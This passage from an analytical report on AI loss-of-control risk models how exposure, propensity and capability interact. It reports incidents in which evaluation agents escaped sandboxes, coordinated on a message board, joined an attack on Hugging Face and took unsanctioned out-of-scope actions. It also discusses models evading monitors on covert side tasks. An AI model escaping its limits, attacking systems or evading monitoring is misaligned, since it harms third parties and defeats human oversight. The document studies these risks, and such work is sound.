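where G is granted exposure, q is the probability that the agent gets past its limits during the period, and A is the extra exposure it would then have.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sandboxed agent has a granted exposure of $1,000 a month, and that $10 million would be at stake if it escaped. If the chance of escape is one in 10,000 a month, acquired exposure adds $1,000 a month, so an estimate based only on permissions is half the true total. If a better model is ten times as likely to escape, total exposure rises 5.5-fold, from $2,000 to $11,000 a month, even with the same permissions.

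The exposure elasticity is therefore above zero even when permissions are fixed. With G and A held constant, it equals the acquired share of total exposure multiplied by the elasticity of q. If q grows in proportion to capability, the elasticity in this example is 0.5 at the start and 0.91 after the tenfold rise. A tightly confined agent has so little granted exposure that acquired exposure can make up most of its total. Ignoring acquired exposure may therefore cause the largest relative error for the agents that look safest judging by their permissions. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of q, and better sandboxes would lower q.

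Acquired exposure is also closely tied to propensity, because an agent usually has to break a rule to get it. The Hugging Face attack shows how much this link can affect a risk estimate. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 20,000, about 6 per cent reached the message board and 3.5 per cent joined the attack. An analyst who treated these rates as independent would multiply 0.06 by 0.035 and expect 42 agents to have both the access and the willingness to attack. There were about 700, so the estimate would be too low by a factor of about 17. That is the largest error possible when 6 per cent of agents have access, and it arises because all the attackers in the count used the board. If OpenAI launched more than 20,000 agents, the error would be larger. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90 per cent took part.

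Agents can also share their gains with one another. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If they are isolated, two get out on average. There is an 86 per cent chance that at least one finds a way out, and if the first to succeed tells 1,000 others how to follow, the expected number outside rises to roughly 860. Multiplying one agent's chance of getting out by the number of agents would still give two, and so would miss nearly all of the expected escapes.

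### Was misconfiguration the main cause?

A sceptic could argue that these incidents are better evidence of careless testing than of capable models. OpenAI ran its agents without the protections that its customers' agents have. In the company's later tests, the standard ChatGPT instructions and software reduced how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. Nearly all the trouble also came from tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, yet those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task the models had never solved was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one they had solved.

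People also missed chances to stop it. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' activity, but they decided the evaluation did not need to stop. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring and governance had significant gaps. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

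AISI also made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation.

Misconfiguration is therefore a necessary but not sufficient part of the explanation. AISI says that the faulty prompts do "not fully explain" the behaviour, because in some runs the agent went out of bounds even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended. OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. According to CyberScoop, the company concluded that alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match those of its developers, had failed as much as security had. A weaker model with the same settings would probably have stayed inside, as the earlier models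 did in the GitHub case.

Risk estimates should also include misconfigurations, because deployers will keep making them. Suppose 2 per cent of a company's runs lack the usual protections, and agents in those runs are 100 times as likely to attempt something harmful. Those runs would account for two-thirds of all harmful attempts. An analyst who used the propensity measured under normal settings would underestimate the rate of attempts by a factor of about three, before allowing for any extra exposure in the unprotected runs.

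The better objection to a pessimistic reading is that more capable models do not necessarily try to exceed their limits more often. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, with tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests and the more capable Astra in none. Propensity can therefore fall from one model to the next while capability rises, which would lower q even if the newer model were better at getting out when it tried. This result calls for some caution. OpenAI designed the test around an incident whose lessons it had already applied to Astra, and a model might have behaved better because it recognised the test.

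### Incident counts without denominators

Of AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 from GPT-5.6 Sol. It is tempting to conclude that Mythos 5 is eight or nine times as dangerous, but the counts alone can't support that. If Mythos 5 had made 100 runs and Sol 10, the same counts would have given Sol the higher rate. AISI did publish the number of runs for both models:

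| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took about seven times as many unsanctioned actions per run as Sol (9 in 43 against 1 in 35). If the runs were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. But they were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. If the nine Mythos runs trace back to only two independent starts, the comparison is 2 in 43 against 1 in 35, which is no evidence of a difference.

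The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in 21 per cent of its runs, as Mythos 5 did, would have a 12 per cent chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

The rate per run is a crude measure, because an agent that works for longer has more chances to overstep. AISI's summary of the incident does not give the number of actions per run. If Mythos 5 took 2,000 unreviewed actions in a typical run and Sol took 300, Mythos 5 would have overstepped once in about 5,060 actions and Sol once in about 5,250. The sevenfold gap per run would then come almost entirely from Mythos 5 taking more actions in each run.

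A risk estimate that multiplies a rate by exposure should use the same unit for both, either actions or runs. Multiplying a rate per run by the number of actions would count a model's persistence twice, because the rate per run already reflects how many actions the model takes.

The Hugging Face figures have a similar gap. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's research model and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, but these shares can't be converted to rates without the number of agents launched on each model. Wijk and colleagues had records of the agents that interacted with the message board, 1,074 on the research model and 122 on Sol. If there were 700 attackers, roughly 62 per cent of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 29 per cent of Sol's. Even this comparison may not be fair, because most agents joined on 11 July and any whose runs had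 ended by then had no opportunity to take part.

The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active. To make the results comparable, investigators would also need to report how many runs and unreviewed actions each model had, including those in which nothing went wrong, and how thoroughly they looked for incidents. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed, so the number of known incidents could rise without any model behaving worse.

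## How published risk assessments treat exposure

Investigators can count only incidents that have already happened, but developers and researchers also publish assessments of harms that have not happened yet. Each assessment rests on some assumption about exposure, stated or not. It may treat exposure as a factor, fold it into another factor or leave it out. Where exposure is included, it may or may not depend on how capable the system is, and that choice determines whether a mistake understates or overstates the risk.

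### Attempts and success at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examines whether the model might, on its own initiative, act inside a powerful organisation in ways that make later disasters more likely. It covers six pathways, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden weaknesses planted in code, and an unmonitored copy of the model running on the company's computers. It excludes honest mistakes by the model and deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

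Anthropic treats risk as the chance that the model attempts a harmful action multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds, but it describes both in words rather than numbers. Its alignment assessment covers the first, and its monitoring and security assessment covers the chance that an attempt gets past the company's defences. For each pathway, Anthropic rates its reasons for reassurance, such as code review, as weak or moderate.

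Anthropic's risk assessment of Mythos Preview treats exposure as background evidence and does not assess it separately. Anthropic's staff use the model for research, model training, security and safeguards, with frequent human involvement in only some settings. The model can't manage access controls, but it has the opportunity to take most of the actions in the six risk pathways, so Anthropic takes the cautious approach of not relying on limited access to rule any of them out.

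Published risk assessments give less attention to how often the model runs, although the chance of at least one harmful attempt depends on it. Anthropic reports that the model was dishonest about breaking rules, or tried to make this harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002 per cent of its responses, or two in a million. If the model itself did not change, there could be up to 10 such cases a month at 5 million monthly responses (an invented figure) and up to 100 at 50 million.

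Anthropic also leaves out every risk pathway that involves outside use, because only a small set of customers had access to the model. That was reasonable in April, but an assessment of a later Mythos model with wider access would have to include those pathways.

Anthropic links exposure to capability in two illustrations of how likely serious harm would be. If models could not reliably do complex technical work, and people reviewed and reworked everything they produced, serious harm would be very unlikely. If models routinely carried out large technical projects with very little oversight, as senior staff do, the concern would be greater. Anthropic expects that people would give that much freedom to models about as capable as its own research scientists.

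The illustrations change capability and oversight together, so they can't show how much each one matters. To separate their effects, Anthropic would also need to consider a weak model that nobody checks and a strong model with a person reviewing every step. The pairing is still a plausible forecast of what companies will do, and it makes it less likely that the assessment leaves out the link between capability and oversight.

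The clearest example of the link concerns poor work on safety research. Anthropic is somewhat reassured that it does not yet trust Claude with any critical part of its research without human review. It thinks selective poor work on a priority project would be unlikely to produce a fundamentally wrong conclusion or to more than quadruple the time an experiment takes. It rates this protection as moderate and expects it to weaken as models become more reliable, because people will check them less. Applying the moderate rating to a later model would therefore understate the risk.

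Another link in the same pathway, between the scale of harm and the chance of detection, reduces risk. Anthropic argues that rare, mild sabotage could pass unnoticed but would do little damage, while frequent, severe sabotage would attract researchers' attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mild and severe sabotage are equally likely. Mild sabotage does 1 unit of harm and goes unnoticed 90 per cent of the time, while severe sabotage does 100 units and goes unnoticed 10 per cent of the time. Multiplying the average harm by the average chance of going unnoticed gives about 25 units. The true average harm from unnoticed sabotage is about 5.5 units, so ignoring the link would overstate the risk more than fourfold.

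The two assessments are also less independent than they look, because both rely on tests of whether the model can act covertly. In one test, the model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Its success rate was about 3.8 per cent on transcripts with long written reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. If such tests understate the model's ability, it could have hidden bad intentions from the alignment assessment and could also evade monitoring, so both assessments would be too optimistic.

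Suppose, for example, that there is a 90 per cent chance that the tests are right, and that if they are, the chance of an attempt is 1 per cent and the chance that it succeeds is also 1 per cent. If the tests are wrong, these chances are 10 and 50 per cent. The average chance of an attempt is then 1.9 per cent and the average chance of success is 5.9 per cent. Multiplying these averages gives 0.11 per cent, but the true probability of a successful attempt is 0.51 per cent, more than four times as high. Anthropic does not multiply any numbers, so it does not make this error, but a reader who treated "unlikely to try" and "unlikely to succeed" as separate reassurances would.

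### The careful guide on the harder climb

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model up to then and probably its riskiest. The system card explains this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A seasoned, careful guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does, because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to more remote and dangerous places, where the added danger can outweigh the guide's extra care.

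As an invented example, suppose the novice makes a serious mistake on 2 per cent of climbs, but the routes are easy, so only one mistake in 100 injures a client. That is one injury in 5,000 climbs. The seasoned guide makes a serious mistake on only 0.5 per cent of climbs, but the routes are hard, so one mistake in five injures a client. That is one injury in 1,000 climbs, five times the novice's rate, even though the seasoned guide makes a quarter as many mistakes.

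A client who has already chosen a hard route should still hire the seasoned guide, since the novice would have one injury in 250 climbs there. Similarly, a new model could be safer than the old one for a fixed job with fixed permissions, yet riskier across all the jobs people give it.

The comparison with a guide is imperfect because a guide's skill only makes accidents rarer, whereas an AI's skill also makes a harmful attempt more likely to succeed. A more capable model might therefore be riskier even with the same exposure.

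The system card gives three reasons why capability adds risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts on a bad intention or a misunderstanding. It often chooses methods that an ordinary user would not expect, so casual checking catches less. And people can get more useful work out of it by giving it more autonomy and more powerful tools, which tempts them to watch it less closely. Only the last reason requires the deployer to change anything. An analyst who tracked only permissions and hours of review would miss that the same review catches less when the model's methods are harder to follow.

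Anthropic's use of Mythos Preview followed this pattern. The system card reports that the company saw unusually high reliability and alignment in early use, and then used the model broadly, often with wider access and less frequent human involvement than it had allowed earlier models. Anthropic therefore increased exposure in response to apparent good behaviour as well as skill. If a company doubles a model's exposure after tests suggest that its propensity has halved, and capability is unchanged, risk stays the same if the tests are right but doubles if propensity has not changed.

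Anthropic concludes that safeguards at their present level will not keep risk low, because a much more capable model with the same observed propensities would probably pose more risk. If the chance of success and exposure both rise in proportion to capability (an exposure elasticity of 1), safeguards must become four times as effective with each doubling of capability to hold risk constant.

### A score with no deployment factor

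Huang and colleagues calculate a loss-of-control score, M × C × E, by multiplying values for motive, capability and monitoring evasion. To get these values, they run 29 tasks, average the results into 13 aspects such as power-seeking, cyber capability and deception, and average the aspects into the three factors.

None of the factors measures exposure. Huang and colleagues classify autonomy as a capability, and the tests for it cover the separate steps of self-replication and the repair of faults in real software. These tests measure how much a model can do alone, not how much a deployer lets it do alone. Huang and colleagues compare their framework with risk reports from METR and Anthropic built around means, motive and opportunity, but their score replaces opportunity with monitoring evasion. One of the criminological theories they cite, Cohen and Felson's routine activity approach (1979),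 holds that crime occurs when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. The score has no counterpart to the suitable target.

Averaging before multiplying also assumes that every combination of aspects matters equally. Five motive aspects, three capability aspects and five evasion aspects make 75 combinations, and the product of the three averages equals the average of the product over all 75. Suppose a model scores 0.8 for sycophancy and 0.2 for power-seeking, an average of 0.5, and 0.6 for deception and 0.2 for sabotage, an average of 0.4. Multiplying the averages gives 0.20. If sycophancy led only to deception and power-seeking only to sabotage, the correct score would be 0.26, and with the pairs swapped it would be 0.14. For individual scenarios, Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying only the aspects that the scenario involves.

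Every model in the validation faced the same 400 simulated cases, so the score's strong correlation with failure rates does not reflect differences in exposure. Those differences could easily change the ranking. The highest overall score, 0.17, is less than three times the lowest, 0.06, so if customers gave the lowest-scoring model three times the exposure of the highest-scoring one, it would come out slightly riskier. If more capable models generally get more exposure, the score understates their risk relative to weaker ones.

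The paper also includes a small test of whether the factors multiply. Training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B against its worst motives reduced its failure rate from 32 to 25 per cent. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect reduced it to 30 per cent. With both measures the rate was 22 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent if the two effects multiplied and 23 per cent if they added. Sampling error in 400 cases is about two percentage points, so the result fits either rule. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that how the factors interact is still an open question.

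### Acting on permissions without measuring capability

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite approach. They set capability and propensity aside, because researchers do not agree on which ones an AI system would need to escape control, which smaller skills make these up, or at what level they become dangerous. Instead, they recommend acting on three things outside the model:

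- The deployment context is the intended use together with the environment in which the system runs.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which the system can affect the world, such as an email account.
- Permissions are the authorisations to use those affordances, such as leave to send an email without asking.

A deployer would first ask whether the context is high-stakes, as in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. It would then grant only the affordances and permissions that the task requires. It can take both steps without forecasting what the next model can do, which is an advantage when forecasts are poor.

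The minimum access an agent needs depends on its task, and better agents tend to get harder tasks. An agent that summarises server logs only needs to read them, while an agent that repairs servers has to be able to change them. Even if each has only the access its work requires, the second has far more exposure. Limiting access in this way therefore leaves much of the link between capability and exposure in place. To break the link, a deployer would also have to refuse to give agents some tasks, and Stix and colleagues recommend forgoing certain deployments in high-stakes contexts.

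Stix and colleagues' forecast, unlike their framework, depends on capability. They expect economic and strategic pressure to bring more capable systems into more important work with broader permissions. Unless society manages this carefully, they think it will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and capability that misalignment or a malfunction could lead to a loss of control.

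They also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions. This would make granted exposure harder to distinguish from acquired exposure. The log would record a person's approval, so an analyst would classify the access as granted even though the deployer never planned to give it.

Stix and colleagues do not estimate the probability of any scenario, so they have no product to correct. Someone could still misuse the framework by ranking deployments on context, affordances and permissions alone. A weak and a strong agent in the same job would then rank equally, which would overstate the weak agent's risk and understate the strong agent's.

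The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, covers both capability and the deployment environment, but it synthesises research and does not combine the two into a single estimate. A reader who wanted to estimate risk by multiplying capability by exposure would have to supply the link between them.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) leave exposure out almost entirely in their review of the experimental evidence, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rate 19 studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judge loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. They rate each property separately and do not model how the properties combine.

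They also exclude passive loss of control, in which competition or trust leads people to hand important decisions to AI systems until nobody can oversee them effectively. In that scenario, people lose control through growing exposure, so the exclusion removes the case where the link between exposure and capability probably matters most.

The review may underestimate or overestimate real-world risk. No study in it had high external validity, so none gives strong grounds for expecting the same results in real deployment. Uuk and colleagues think this may lead to underestimates. But they also note that they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results, and some of those results came from prompts that no ordinary user would write.

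### Retries as exposure

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives exposure a precise meaning, the number of attempts an agent may make at a task. At each attempt, the agent may complete the task properly (with probability s), stop safely or ask for help (g), or do something outside its approved limits that takes effect (e). Otherwise it tries again, until it has used up its budget of K attempts. If the probabilities stay constant and no monitor ends the run, the chance of an escape is

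F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

where h = s + g + e. The term in square brackets is the chance that the run has ended by attempt K, and e/h is the share of endings that are escapes.

Some invented numbers show how capability enters:

| Case | s | g | e | K | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 20 | 7.2% |
| Better model, same tasks | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 20 | 3.0% |
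| Better model, harder tasks, more retries | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 100 | 7.7% |
| The same, but better at getting past limits | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 100 | 14.3% |
| Current model, impossible task | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 20 | 15.2% |

On the same tasks, the more capable model is safer because it finishes sooner and has fewer chances to overstep its limits. That benefit disappears if the deployer gives it tasks that are as hard for it as the old ones were for the old model. If the new model is also better at getting past those limits, the risk is about twice that of the old model on the old tasks.

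The formula also shows that risk need not be proportional to exposure, although a simple risk product assumes it is. Raising the retry budget from 20 to 100 barely changes the result when most runs end within 20 attempts. On the impossible task, the same increase would roughly double the chance of escape, from 15 to 32 per cent.

A deployer can use the formula to set a limit on attempts. To keep the chance of escape at or below 5 per cent, the current model could have at most seven attempts, while the better model would need no limit on the same tasks. Bouke warns that such limits hold only if the probabilities do not change with the number of attempts allowed. An agent that knows it has two attempts left might behave differently from one that knows it has 50.

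The budget itself does not depend on capability in this model, so a forecaster who expects stronger agents to get more retries has to raise K separately. Part of the link is already in e, which Bouke splits into two parts:

e = a × b

Here a is the probability that the agent attempts something outside its limits, and b is the probability that the environment lets the attempt take effect. Both depend on the same history of the run, so the product is exact. But Bouke points out that the two factors do not separate causes neatly. An agent that has just hit a barrier may become more or less likely to try again, and whether a barrier holds depends on which attempt the agent chose. So b partly reflects the agent's skill, and an analyst who multiplied a × b by a separate capability score would count that skill twice.

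Bouke cites two evaluations that recorded both attempts and effects. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82 per cent of runs and carried them out in 41 per cent, so half of the runs with an attempt ended in a violation. In the other, 23 of 25 runs included an attempt, but only 3 of those 23 had an effect, about one in eight. The violation rates alone (41 per cent against 12) would make the second model look much better behaved, although it attempted prohibited actions slightly more often. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap the environment caused.

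Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret because blocked attempts rarely lead to an incident report. In 20 of the 22 incidents that Bouke examined, the environment allowed an action outside the approved limits to take effect, and the other two were experiments designed to contain the result. Even if environments blocked 99 in 100 attempts, the reports would mostly describe the one that succeeded, so these figures don't show how often environments fail to stop such actions. Evaluations could supply counts of blocked attempts, but only 11 of the 102 that he reviewed fully recorded them separately from successful ones, and none recorded everything the model needs.

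### Carlsmith's chain of conditional probabilities

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the link between capability and exposure part of the structure of his estimate. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he made public in 2021, he considers AI systems that match or exceed the best humans at powerful skills such as hacking, persuasion and research, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would help those plans. He then estimates six probabilities for the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true:

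| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended, high-impact ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
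| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives 5.1 per cent. The estimate accounts for deployment through incentives, the attractiveness of flawed systems, and the situations that deployed systems meet, but it has no separate figure for how much access those systems have. The premise about high-impact failure combines propensity, capability and exposure into one probability, so correlation among the three cannot distort the product, but anyone estimating that probability still has to consider the correlation.

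There is therefore a good answer to the objection that the chain ignores linked factors. Suppose very capable systems would also get wide access to important infrastructure. A reader who has properly assumed that such systems exist, and that people have strong incentives to deploy them, will already have included that access in the estimated chance of high-impact failure. Correcting for the link afterwards would count it twice.

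The objection is that people rarely condition so thoroughly on earlier premises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, calls one version of this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people split an outcome into many steps and estimate the later ones without fully accounting for what the earlier ones imply. A reader who reaches the fourth premise should be imagining a world in which the systems exist, companies badly want to deploy them, and safe versions are much harder to build, but could easily answer for a more ordinary world instead.

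A reader might put the probability of high-impact failure at 65 per cent when thinking of any world in which such systems exist, but at 90 per cent after taking into account the incentives and the difficulty of alignment. If the other five probabilities stay the same, replacing 0.65 with 0.9 raises the final estimate from 5.1 to 7.1 per cent. Certainty in that premise would raise it only to 7.9 per cent, so poor conditioning in this one place can make the estimate too low by a factor of at most 1.54 (1/0.65).

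A reader who supplied a completely unconditional probability could make a larger mistake. There is a 20.8 per cent chance that the first three premises are all true. If high-impact failure could happen only when all three are true, and had a 65 per cent chance in that case, its overall probability would be 13.5 per cent. Using 13.5 per cent instead of 65 per cent in the chain would discount for the first three premises twice and give a final estimate of 1.1 per cent, almost five times too low.

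Errors in several premises also compound. If the second to fifth probabilities were each too low by a tenth of their value, correcting them would raise the final estimate from 5.1 to 7.5 per cent. Conditioning thoroughly on the earlier premises can also lower a probability. For example, a trillion dollars of damage might alarm governments into restricting AI, so someone who pictured that damage first might judge permanent loss of human power less likely than someone who had not.

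In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. A higher probability of high-impact failure could explain only part of that increase, because raising it to 100 per cent and leaving the other probabilities unchanged gives an overall estimate of 7.9 per cent. At least one of the other probabilities must have risen.
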